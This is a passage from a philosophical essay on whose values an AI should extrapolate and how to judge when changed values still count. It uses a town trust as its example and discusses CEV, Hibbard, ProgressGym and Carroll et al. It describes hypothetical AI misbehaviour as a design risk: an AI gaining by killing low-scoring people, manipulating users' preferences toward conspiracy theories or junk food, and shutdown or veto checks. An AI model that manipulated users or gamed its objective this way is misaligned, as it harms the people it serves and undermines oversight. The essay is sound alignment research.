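The biological change looks more dramatic, but on Ghiselin's view the founders had no defining biological properties to lose. Interbreeding doesn't supply a dividing line, because each generation could have children with members of the one before, even though the fortieth could not have had them with the first. "Able to interbreed with" is not transitive, so it can't mark out one lasting population, just as similarity can't mark out one lasting person. Anyone who needs a line has the same options as with Ruth's operations.

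The structural answer could change if the charter reserved citizenship for human beings, because the founders' rules would then restrict who could fill the positions. The residents would still have to decide whether being "human" meant resembling the founders or descending from them.

Biological difference is also a poor measure of how much values have changed. Genes that protect against malaria could make the residents very different from the founders but leave their views on the hospital unchanged. A much smaller alteration that removed sympathy for strangers might change nearly everything the trustee has to extrapolate. If living residents altered their own bodies over thirty years, there would be no turnover, and the question would be whether each of them had survived, as in Parfit's spectra.

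The accounts split more evenly over replacement by newcomers. If the two groups never have children together, the founders' lineage dies out in the town, while the charter and customs may carry on. If they do, the result depends on how one measures descent, because most residents can descend from the founders while getting hardly any of their ancestry from them. Suppose that in each generation 10 per cent of residents have moved in from outside and the rest are children of two residents paired at random. After ten generations, an average resident would get only about 35 per cent of her ancestry from the founders (0.9 to the power 10), but about 89 per cent of residents would have at least one founder among their ancestors. After fifty generations, the average share would fall to 0.5 per cent, but the proportion with a founding ancestor would still be about 89 per cent.

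Children add to a town's turnover just as people who move there do, so turnover alone is no reason to treat newcomers as a threat to the town's identity and children as its continuation. Children replace people who held views of their own, and they may end up with quite different ones. If the trustee includes them because they grew up under the town's institutions and learned its ways, a family that moved there forty years ago has much the same claim. If the trustee includes them only because of their ancestry, a founder's great-grandson who has never seen the town should count as well, and consulting him would be a strange way to find out what the people of the town want.

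### Choosing an account for attributing values

No single account is likely to suit every group. Lasagni cites the philosopher Brian Epstein's doubt that any simple framework could cover everything from a family to a working class. The choice of account also depends on what the answer will be used for.

For the town, the charter is the natural way to establish who owns the fund. It explains how the town can own money and owe debts across generations, and it can contain rules for floods, mergers and new arrivals. But the council's decisions may not match what residents want, as the vote on the hospital wing showed, so following "the people of the town" requires asking the residents.

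Humankind has no charter, no offices and no procedure for reaching a decision, so a structural account cannot determine whether humanity in a thousand years is the same population. Descent can, at least roughly, and it would include descendants who were biologically very unlike us. The set account is also useful here, because anyone who extrapolates from the humans alive on a certain day has chosen a set, which stays the same however much the population around it changes. Neither descent nor membership in a set reveals what anyone values. Culture comes closest to that, which also makes it a risky way to decide who belongs.

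The trustee can therefore handle the town much as with Ruth, by settling which population it is first and then measuring how far its values have changed. For a population, the measurement should also separate the people who stayed from those who arrived. Support at any later date is

support = (share of originals left × support among them) + (share of newcomers × support among them)

Suppose after seventy years 49.5 per cent of the residents are originals and 60 per cent of them prefer the hospital, as do 40 per cent of the newcomers. Total support has fallen about thirty points, from 80 per cent to 49.9. The originals who changed their minds account for about ten of those points (0.495 × 20) and the newcomers for about twenty (0.505 × 40).

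The trustee can describe the ten points as the town's founders reconsidering, provided that they actually thought about it. The other twenty points need a different defence, perhaps that people who live with a hospital's closure should have a say in it. That defence would work equally well if the charter had lapsed and the town were strictly a new one.

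## Fixing whose values count and as of what date

The town's trustee can work out how much of the lost support for the hospital comes from founders who changed their minds and how much from newcomers, but neither figure determines whom to consult. The deed names "the people of the town", and somebody has to decide which people those are and as of what date their values count.

A fixed base settles both matters once, as of a stated date, while an updated base revises them as people are born, die or change. A deed can also fix one and update the other. Take the town after seventy years, with the same figures as before. If no newcomer has changed her mind since arriving, four rules give these results:

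| Whose values | As of when | Support for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original residents | The day they signed the deed | 80% |
| Originals still in the town | Today | 60% |
| Everyone now in the town | The day each person joined the list | 59.8% |
| Everyone now in the town | Today | 49.9% |

The churches win only under the last rule, by about twenty votes in 10,000.

### The case for everyone alive

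Yudkowsky would start from humanity as it exists when the process begins. Whoever programs a powerful AI will influence the future enormously, but he thinks programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. To find a fair rule, he imagines that the programmers are members of al-Qaeda, whose values he abhors, but that they are cautious enough to fear they are badly mistaken about something. He would want them to extrapolate from the whole world. They would give him the same advice if he were the programmer, because they could not expect to persuade him to consult only Muslims. The test also rules out a man's claim that it is fair for him to own the world, because Yudkowsky ignores any advice in which the adviser names himself.

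Extrapolating everyone's values also gives people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. Arbital describes including everyone as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Someone who is sure that her own values are the best will still struggle to convince strangers that the AI should follow hers and ignore her neighbour's.

Yudkowsky strongly dislikes giving wiser and kinder people more weight. Programmers who defined wisdom would in effect be choosing the winners, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy". If even the wisest people might not be good enough, he would rather extrapolate everyone towards being wiser.

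These arguments concern fairness and peace among people who can already argue with each other. They don't show that the living are better judges than the dead or the unborn.

### Mammals, the dead and the powerless

Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation. First, including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, humanity's extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as ruling over other suffering animals. Third, because people disagree about animals, it seems fair for those who care most to spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

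The first two reasons would also justify ignoring most of humanity. The AI's builders could say that including everyone might be a mistake, that their own extrapolated wishes would look after everyone else, and that strangers might want terrible things. Arbital acknowledges this and relies on the third reason, which is that other mammals do not sponsor the project, decide whether to allow it, or get angry with people who try to take over the world.

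Arbital treats intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe in the same way. The dead are harder to exclude, because their values would be familiar and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the project's origins. Arbital leaves them out because "the people who are still alive" is a simple line to draw, and because the dead cannot complain. A supermajority of the living could still decide to add them.

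Arbital includes young children and members of uncontacted tribes, although they cannot complain either. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might object, and that including them keeps the rule for whose values count simple.

These reasons support different lists. If a place on the list depends on the power to object, uncontacted tribes lose theirs. If it depends on being present in the future, people who will be born next year have as good a claim as infants and a better one than most people of ninety. Arbital's list is simpler than both alternatives, which helps when people are trying to reach an agreement but is a weak reason to give someone who has been left out.

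### Rival lists

A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that "everyone alive" stands out enough to end the argument, and lists other bases that people might defend.

| Base | Who might propose it |
|---|---|
| Every living person, equally | A democrat |
| Every creature whose wishes one could plausibly extrapolate | Someone concerned about animals |
| Living people, weighted by their current influence | A rich person |
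| Every human who has ever lived, equally | A traditionalist |
| The people who would have existed in future generations | A parent of many children |

The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so the roughly 8 billion alive today would have only about 7 per cent of the votes under the traditionalist's list.

The commenter also thinks that equal weights might cause conflict, because they would massively reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who could then have a reason to resist the project. If the aim is cooperation, it might be more natural to give each person enough influence that nobody gains by opposing the project. One possible answer is that a powerful AI would create so much wealth that nobody would have to lose out. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also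 care about what the rest of the world is like, and their wishes compete for the same resources.

### Deciding who decides

In his 2020 article *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum says designers must decide who has standing, meaning whose views count, how to measure those views, and how to combine them. He argues that designers have to make these decisions at the start and cannot leave them to the AI. An AI that asked people who should have standing would already need to know whom to ask.

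Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983), Frederick Whelan argued that a democracy cannot settle its own membership democratically, because any vote presupposes a list of voters. Suppose Ruth's town votes on a merger with a neighbouring village, and 4,500 of the town's 10,000 residents and 1,800 of the 2,000 villagers want it. The merger fails with 45 per cent in favour if only the town votes, but passes with 52.5 per cent if the villagers vote too. A preliminary vote on who should vote would also need a list of voters.

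A popular answer is that everyone a decision affects should have a vote on it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. He concluded that a consistent version of the principle would include everyone any possible decision might affect, and so would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly every decision.

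This conclusion is highly impractical for a town council, but it supports including at least all living people when applied to an AI that could change the lives of everyone on Earth. Such an AI would also affect future people and animals, so the principle gives no reason to include only living people.

### Letting the base change its own membership

Yudkowsky answers such doubts by treating the first list of whose values count as provisional. The humans alive at the start could vote, through their extrapolated wishes, to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. On this approach, the first list doesn't have to be right, as long as the people on it would correct it after enough thought.

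The risk falls mainly on those left out. If the free citizens of a slaveholding state had been the base, enslaved people would have depended on their masters becoming kinder with reflection. That might have happened, but the enslaved would have had no influence over it. Starting with a wide base avoids this risk, but it makes agreement harder to reach, and a majority can still vote to narrow the list.

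Yudkowsky worries that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they could disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refuses to rule this out in advance, because programmers who adjusted the procedure to get a result they liked would be imposing their own values. He would allow them to switch the AI off and try again, perhaps three times, but not to go through sixteen versions looking for a favourite. A single appointed judge might also look at the predicted outcome and answer only "proceed" or "stop".

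Arbital proposes a more elaborate check. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes would lead to. Extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to the project then approve or reject the result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI starts again but leaves out anyone whose extrapolated self would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if given unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors then vote again, and if they reject the new result, the AI shuts down safely. This protects against a cruel majority, but it also gives contributors a veto that nobody else has.

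Even a small hostile group can be dangerous under the wrong bargaining rule. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with an argument about negotiations in which, if talks fail, one randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would create heaven, the expected value for them of letting the talks fail is

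0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the hostile 1 per cent everything it asked for in return for not creating hell. The bargaining rule is at fault, but Cederborg's argument is a reason to choose the list of whose wishes count jointly with the method of combining those wishes.

### An updated base

The list of people whose values count can be updated over time instead of fixed permanently. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) define the will of humanity at any time as the set of the individual wills of all humans alive then. They picture it as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future, such as "Humans no longer eat animals". Each cell records how well the statement fits what that person wants after deliberation. New rows appear as people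 are born, and the entries change as people learn and grow older.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, works out how a machine might act on such a base. The system first observes people without acting, and builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. A second system then does the acting. To evaluate a possible future, it shows a simulation of that future to each modelled person and asks for a score from 0 to 1. For young children, it asks the model of a parent or guardian. If D is the set of people whose values count, the simplest version of the formula is

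value of a future = (sum of the scores from everyone in D) ÷ (number of people in D)

The modelled people can explore the consequences of a choice, but Hibbard does not otherwise idealise them.

The results depend on when the machine measures people's values. Suppose residents today would score a new hospital at 0.7 and a world where surgeons had altered everyone's brain at 0.1, but the altered residents would score their own world at 1. A machine that used the future residents' scores would choose the surgery. Hibbard therefore judges the future by people's present values, which in this case favor the hospital.

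He also fixes the membership of D as of the present. If D included everyone alive in the future, the machine could raise the average by creating people who were easy to please. For example, a town of 10,000 with an average score of 0.5 would reach 0.95 if it gained 90,000 residents who gave everything a 1.

In a section called "Evolving Humanity", Hibbard adds periodic updates to this fixed base. The machine should regularly learn a new model of the world, perhaps at every step, and replace people's old values with their current ones. He accepts that letting a machine's goals change is risky, but thinks it is riskier for them to stop matching what people value. The designers would build in the updates so that they happen whether or not the machine's current goals favour them.

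Hibbard's design therefore combines both kinds of base. Each time the machine plans, it uses the values people have at that moment, which may change before it plans again.

### The danger in removing the dead

Updating the list of people whose values count requires a rule for those who die. Hibbard keeps them in D with a score of 0, because removing them could reward the machine for killing people who give low scores. Suppose four residents give a future scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.7. If the fourth resident died and her score were removed, the average would rise to 0.9. If her score were set to 0 instead, the average would fall to 0.675.

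The machine could also remove people only after they had actually died, just before its next calculation. Hibbard thinks this would give the machine no motive to kill, but would be inconsistent with how it chooses actions to maximise expected value.

Death causes more trouble for a rule that considers only the least satisfied person, which Hibbard adapts from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. If the dead score 0, the lowest score is always 0 and nothing the machine does can raise it. If the dead are left out, the machine gains when the least satisfied person dies. Hibbard settles on a compromise that averages everyone's scores but gives more weight to improvements for people with low scores.

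A person who died a century ago scores 0 in every future the machine evaluates, so keeping her on the list gives her no influence over its choices, though it does protect the living. Konya and colleagues count only living people for now, and leave open whether a person's will should have a role after death.

The town faces a milder version of the same danger. If residents lose their votes when they leave, a council that wants churches can gain by making life unpleasant for supporters of the hospital.

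### A consensus that can lead anywhere

Hibbard's formulas do not determine who joins D. As "one approach", he suggests that the members at each step decide by consensus who counts as human at the next step. D could then include new kinds of beings, created in new ways, who deserve to have their values represented.

Used as a test of who belongs in the base, the rule has the form of a sorites argument:

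1. First premise: the humans alive today belong in the base.
2. Step premise: if the members at one step belong in the base, so does everyone they agree to count as human.
3. Conclusion: everyone in the base after any number of steps belongs there.

Each step differs very little from the one before, and refusing someone whom all the current members accept would seem arbitrary. But "would count as human", like "able to interbreed with", is not a transitive relation, so after thousands of steps the base could consist of beings whom nobody alive today would call human and who care about nothing that people care about now.

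How fast the base can drift depends on what "consensus" means. Suppose beings differ along a scale from 0 to 100, today's humans are all at 0, and everyone accepts newcomers within one point of herself. If every member has a veto, nobody above 1 can join while any of today's humans is alive. With 100-year lifespans, the base can then drift by at most about one point a century, and would need about 10,000 years to reach 100. If a simple majority is enough, newcomers at 1 can start admitting beings at 2 as soon as they outnumber the original members. A majority could also expel people already in D, as Yudkowsky feared, because the members redefine the whole of D each time.

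A defender of the rule could accept the conclusion and compare the base to a club, whose members are legitimate if existing members properly admitted them, however little they resemble the founders. That is a good account of membership, but it is little help to anyone who set up the base to find out what a particular population wanted, because proper admission does not guarantee that any of the original values have survived.

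The drift would stop if newcomers had to be acceptable to the people on the original list, just as the trustee can compare Ruth as she is each January with the woman who signed the deed. But this would give the first generation a permanent veto over everyone who came later.

### The ancient Greeks

The main objection to such a veto is a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks built a superintelligence. In Arbital's version, they would have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle, and every later generation would have had to live with the result. Hibbard similarly asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

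Arbital replies that the Greeks could have asked the machine to extrapolate their values instead of giving it a list of them. The base, meaning the people whose values count, can be fixed without fixing their values. A base that included everyone alive in Greece would also have included the slaves, who may have had different ideas about glory.

This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. The extrapolation would still have started from the Greeks' values, and nobody knows whether enough learning and argument would have led them away from those values. They might also have switched the machine off because the predicted result contained no glorious deaths. An updated base would have given later generations a say even if the extrapolation from the Greeks had gone wrong.

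But updating the base incorporates every change people undergo, whatever its cause. Arbital notes that we can't simply ask a machine to predict what people will think in a thousand years, partly because the machine would affect the answer. Even without its influence, people might by then have accidentally made themselves permanently blissful while trying to alter their brains. With an updated base, their contentment would count as approval, since nobody would be left who objected. Extrapolation from a fixed base at least counts only changes that come from learning, argument or self-understanding.

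Updating also gives influence to whichever groups grow fastest. If a group that makes up 10 per cent of a population grows by 2 per cent a year while everyone else's numbers stay the same, it becomes the majority after about 111 years without persuading anybody. Democracies already accept this, and it would be hard to prevent without denying people a vote. But it means the values in an updated base can change even when nobody has found a reason to change their mind.

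The strength of the two objections depends on the design. The case of the Greeks is decisive against freezing what people want today, but much weaker against a fixed base whose members can revise their values through extrapolation. The objection that an updated base could become anything is strongest when updates are automatic and nobody compares the result with the original base.

The most defensible arrangement is therefore a fixed starting base that can hand authority to its successors. Many people alive today would presumably want their grandchildren to have a say, and if that wish survived reflection, the base would choose to update itself. It could also refuse if it foresaw that an update would lead to permanent bliss. This is close to Yudkowsky's proposal, in which the first procedure can replace itself. Its weakness is that whether future people get a say depends on the first generation's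 generosity and the accuracy of the extrapolation. Hibbard's built-in updates would give them a say regardless.

### Predicting the values of later centuries

Another way to avoid freezing present values is to predict how they will change and align an AI with the prediction. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built an early test of this idea. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each of nine centuries, they trained a smaller and a larger version of the language model Llama 3 on that century's text. The 18 models stood in for people of the time.

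To compare values, they put 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews to a model and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. An AI system then moved through the centuries one at a time and learned from the preferences of each century's stand-in. Qiu and colleagues set three tasks:

- Follow: match the values of the current century.
- Predict: match the values of later centuries.
- Coevolve: interact with stand-ins that also learn from the AI, and keep their values close to the historical path or ahead of it.

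One family of methods retrained the AI on each new century's preferences. Another projected past changes in preferences into the future. For example, if support for an answer rose from 40 to 50 per cent in a century, a straight-line projection would give 60 per cent for the next century and 70 for the one after. The table gives the best scores with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

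| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on each century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Retraining, which does not try to forecast, matched future values best. Second-order extrapolation came first only when the AI and the stand-ins influenced each other. Extrapolation did help on the prediction task with another training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5, but this was still below every score in the "Predict" column.

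Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive, and report that the stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. More than 99 per cent of the documents were in English. A modern language model cleaned up the old texts and put them into modern English, which may also have modernised some of the ideas. The texts over-represent people who could write and get published, so a stand-in for the fifteenth century is a poor guide to what most people alive then wanted.

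A deeper problem is that two of the three tasks reward closeness to the values of later centuries, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. If cruelty had become steadily more popular since 1221, the same scoring would have rewarded an AI for becoming cruel early. Even a perfect forecast of what people will value would also not settle what they would value with more knowledge.

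Updating from living people can mistake noise for moral change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes changes in moral preference that come from experience and reflection, which an AI should learn, from inconsistent answers caused by tiredness or inattention, which it should ignore. The study trained models on the preferences of individuals and whole groups, and found that errors grew over time for participants with unstable responses. In a town divided almost equally between the hospital and the churches, a trustee who updated every year could switch the money back and forth because of noise alone.

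### Writing the date into the deed

Even "currently existing humans" needs a date. Designers might list the people whose values count when they begin work, when they finish or when they switch the AI on. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, so choosing a date ten years later would add more than a billion people to the list and remove about 600 million.

A future date invites manipulation. If the town announces that everyone living there next January will count, a developer who wants the money spent on churches has months to move supporters in. A past date avoids this, but excludes everyone who has been born or moved there since.

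Updating the base also takes time. Konya and colleagues imagine that every person on Earth contributes one statement about the future and then spends every moment of a year judging other people's statements, at ten seconds each. Each person would have judged only 0.04 per cent of the statements, and judging them all would take more than thirty lifetimes. Any base therefore relies on samples and predictions, and some entries will be out of date before anyone uses them. Some values change more slowly than others, so a trustee could review people's views on killing once in a generation and their views on the current government every year.

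For the town, a sensible deed would name everyone living there on the day before it was announced and require a review every twenty-five years. At each review, all current residents would have a say, and the trustee would publish comparisons with both the previous review and the original deed. Residents could then see how much the town had changed in total, even if no single review had shown much change.

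## Judging how the change came about

The trustee's published comparisons would show the residents how far the town's views had moved since it signed the deed, but not why. Suppose support for the hospital falls from 80 per cent to 50. In one history, residents nurse their parents, read the hospital's accounts and argue at meetings. In another, a firm that restores churches owns the local newspaper for thirty years and chooses every story with the fund in mind. The figures could be the same, yet most people would follow the residents' new views more readily in the first history.

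To justify that preference, the trustee needs a standard for accepting a change. The standard could require that people approved of every step, that the people at the start would have approved of the result, or that the change had the right kind of cause.

### Approval of every step

The essayist Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, whatever the price. But a man 99 per cent as pacifist as Gandhi is unlikely to hurt anybody, and Gandhi could give the money to charity, so he takes the pill and then gets the same offer again.

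Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming at most five percentage points less reluctant to kill than he is now. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But the man who decides about the sixth pill is already down to 95 per cent, and he plans to stop at 90. The man at 90 plans to stop at 85. After a hundred pills he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill. The man who took each pill approved of it, but the original Gandhi would have approved of only the first five.

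Approving every step can lead to disaster even when a person's values stay the same. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can try out the settings, but must then either stay where he was or move up by one. He can never move back down, and each step up earns him $10,000. He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so every week moving up seems to earn him another $10,000 for no extra pain. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would return all the money to be back at 0.

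His mistake is to rely on comparing neighbouring settings. If we can give the pain at each setting a dollar value, the thousand steps together added more than $10 million worth of pain, so at least one of them added more than the $10,000 he got for it. Comparing that setting with the one before would not reveal this, because they feel the same. Comparing each setting with 0 would show him roughly when the pain began to outweigh the money.

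Both men can protect themselves by setting a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills or, if he doesn't trust himself, give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. The oath makes five a place to stop, though the number is otherwise arbitrary. The self-torturer could use his first experiments to choose setting 15 and resolve to go no further.

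When he reaches 15, though, he will prefer 16, and it may seem irrational to follow an old plan he no longer likes. Quinn answers that he should still follow a reasonable plan if, when he made it, he correctly anticipated everything that has happened since, including his later preferences. The man knew all along that he would want to go on at 15. If he instead discovered that the current was curing his arthritis, he would have a good reason to reconsider.

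The town could write a similar line into its deed. The trustee might follow the residents' wishes until support for the hospital had fallen by twenty points in total, and after that ask them to name something they had learned since the signing. Someone other than the current residents would have to enforce this, for the same reason that Gandhi needs a friend. The line would still stop a good change at the same point as a bad one, because it only measures how far the residents' views have moved.

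### Seven Armstrongs

The steps can also take place inside an extrapolation, where nobody offers any money. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, imagines what might happen if an AI extrapolated his own wish to be a better person. Each version of him chooses the values of the next:

1. The real Armstrong wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
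3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to put humans first, so he values all sentient creatures equally.
4. Armstrong 4 notices that "sentient" has no clear definition, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of cases like viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
6. Armstrong 6 reflects that anything might be beautiful to someone, so he values everything.
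7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to wipe out all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He gives the last version no credit for having grown out of him, since he thinks torture could also make him accept any values. Someone might object that he would reach these values by a path he wanted to follow. He replies that now that he knows where the path leads, he wants a different one, even if that means giving up some learning or growth.

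Several of Armstrong's readers thought the fault lay in the individual steps. One pointed out that "value all worthwhile things" just means "value all valuable things", a mistake a wiser Armstrong ought to catch. Another observed that a boundary can matter without being sharp, which Armstrong 4 and Armstrong 5 both overlook. They move from "there is no exact line" to "there is no difference", the same inference used in the heap paradox to conclude that one grain is a heap.

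These criticisms are good, but they judge each step by its reasons. Each version of Armstrong approved of the next, so approval alone would have allowed every step. It is also hard to specify in advance which reasons to reject. One of Armstrong's readers imagines a user showing the seven steps to an AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks which step it should forbid, and on what principle. The user isn't smart enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI asks him which kinds of improvement are safe.

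### Should the past have a veto?

Armstrong wants his present values to take precedence whenever they conflict badly with his extrapolated ones. For a population, this would give the people at the start a veto over what their successors become. Yudkowsky doubts they should have one, which is why he imagines the Americans of 1800 recoiling from the America of 2000. He thinks something about the distant future is guaranteed to horrify us even if, and in fact because, it goes well. For instance, people may have given up private property. He finds the characters in films from the 1950s, only fifty years earlier, stranger than most of the aliens in recent films.

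Horror is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all the changes ahead of us are bad, and that we would be horrified by 90 per cent of the bad ones and 60 per cent of the good ones. If we vetoed every change that horrified us, then out of every hundred changes we would block 45 bad ones and 30 good ones, and let through 5 bad ones and 20 good ones. Only a fifth of the changes let through would be bad, instead of half, but we would have blocked most of the good ones. That may be acceptable if a bad change could be permanent and a blocked good one could be considered again later.

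Someone also has to hold the veto. About one in six Americans was enslaved in 1800, and they would presumably have judged abolition very differently from their owners.

The most limited veto Yudkowsky considers belongs to a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome of an extrapolation and answer only yes or no. He is undecided about whether such a judge is necessary. His general rule is not to trust any part of an AI's design until you have seen that it works better than you do, which favours having one. But a judge can also be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines one who sees parents bereft because their infants have left to become some other kind of mind, along with wise-sounding philosophical justifications for letting them go. He does not expect this to happen, but he admits that if he made ten such predictions, some would be wrong.

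Looking at the outcome could tempt the ancient Greeks to reject a future without glorious deaths. But Arbital points out that if they refuse to look, they may miss a fault that turns the world into paperclips. Arbital suggests that the judge could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so that the programmers learn only the verdict and cannot adjust the outcome to suit themselves. Looking might also be dangerous, because a simulated future could contain things that would damage the mind of anyone who saw them.

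A judge restricted to one word can't meddle, but has to accept or reject every change at once. A judge in 1800 would have had to give a single verdict on interracial marriage, music television and the end of slavery.

It seems fairer to let the people at the start hear the case for a change before they judge it. With enough explanation, they might also come to understand a result that was too distant to make sense to them at first. One of Armstrong's readers suggests simulating an argument between the first and last versions of a person, and accepting the last version's values if the first is convinced. Another reader asks whether hypnosis or clever manipulation would count as convincing. A far more intelligent successor might even regard hypnosis as the considerate way to talk to a lesser mind. The first reader would rule out any method that either side would call unfair if they knew all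 the facts. So the original's approval depends on the process that produced it, and we still need to know which processes are fair.

### The right kind of cause

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, begins with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, a desire that has adjusted to what is available, through a process the fox neither chose nor noticed. He contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and with learning from experience.

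One sign of an adaptive preference is that it tends to reverse when the options change. Suppose the town's hospital closes because it can't find doctors, and ten years later most residents say they never thought much of it. If it reopens and they want it again, they were probably just resigned to losing it. People who have lived both with and without a hospital, and prefer to spend the money on churches, are less likely to switch back. This test can miss resignation that has become permanent, and the trustee may have no way to reopen a hospital to find out.

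Dismissing every preference that began as an adjustment would also be a mistake. Someone too short for basketball may take up running and come to love it. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, argues that such preferences can give people good reasons to act if they would endorse them on reflection.

Reflective endorsement may not be enough when someone else has changed a person's values. Alfred Mele makes this point in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has gradually built her life around philosophy. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so her dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her the same values as Ann overnight. Beth then reflects on her new values and endorses them as fully as Ann does. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous with respect to those values and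 Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control what she valued. Since the two women are now alike in the relevant respects, the difference in their autonomy must come from their histories.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) sets out a test for such histories. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it when she paid attention to that process, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to something that kept her from reflecting, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Ruth's turn to churches probably passes this test, but her new generosity might not if her brother had secretly drugged her. The townspeople's change fails it if they would have objected on learning who chose their newspaper's stories.

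There are several objections to making history matter in this way:

- Harry Frankfurt argued that what counts is whether a person identifies with her desires, however she came by them. If Beth now loves her work, telling her to ignore that love because of where it came from would be little help to her.
- Nobody chooses their upbringing. A child who would have resisted piano lessons may be grateful for them as an adult, and a child raised in a cult may never have thought of resisting. It therefore matters at what age we ask whether she would have resisted.
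- Manipulation can be gradual. The dean could spend ten years praising Beth whenever she stayed late and finding fault whenever she went home. No single remark bypasses her judgement, and the series from honest encouragement to brainwashing has no obvious boundary.

Frankfurt's objection is strongest when applied to how Beth should live now, because she has to live by some values and these are the ones she has. The trustee, however, has a reason to discount the change even if the residents are now sincere. If the trustee follows the new values, the firm that owns the newspaper collects the money, and other firms learn that this works.

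Asking what would have happened if the facts had been different helps to identify gradual manipulation. Residents who nurse their parents and read the accounts would have moved towards the hospital if it had turned out better than they thought. The firm would have printed whatever it took to move residents towards churches, regardless of the facts. Good teachers also want their pupils to reach a particular conclusion, but they give them the means to find out if it is wrong.

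### A machine that can change what people want

An AI system that learns what people want while talking to them every day could be in the newspaper's position without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. When she later asks for junk food, an assistant whose only aim is her future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health. She ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

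Their model extends a standard one called a Markov decision process. The standard model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each move. The machine looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add θ (theta), the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. If *s*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *a*ₜ is the action, then

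value of a course of events = sum over all steps *t* of *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Somebody has to decide which θ to use when scoring policies. The choice makes no difference if one policy is best under every θ the person could reach. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

Bob's situation is ambiguous in this sense. He doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more of them. He scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total for showing him a theory at every step is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A machine that plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him.

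The numbers do not show whether this is bad. A boy who hates his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing could have exactly the same scores as Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that retelling an example without changing its mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right objective from the formal structure alone.

They compare eight objectives, which differ in who does the scoring.

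| Objective | Who scores each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores everything her earlier selves objected to |
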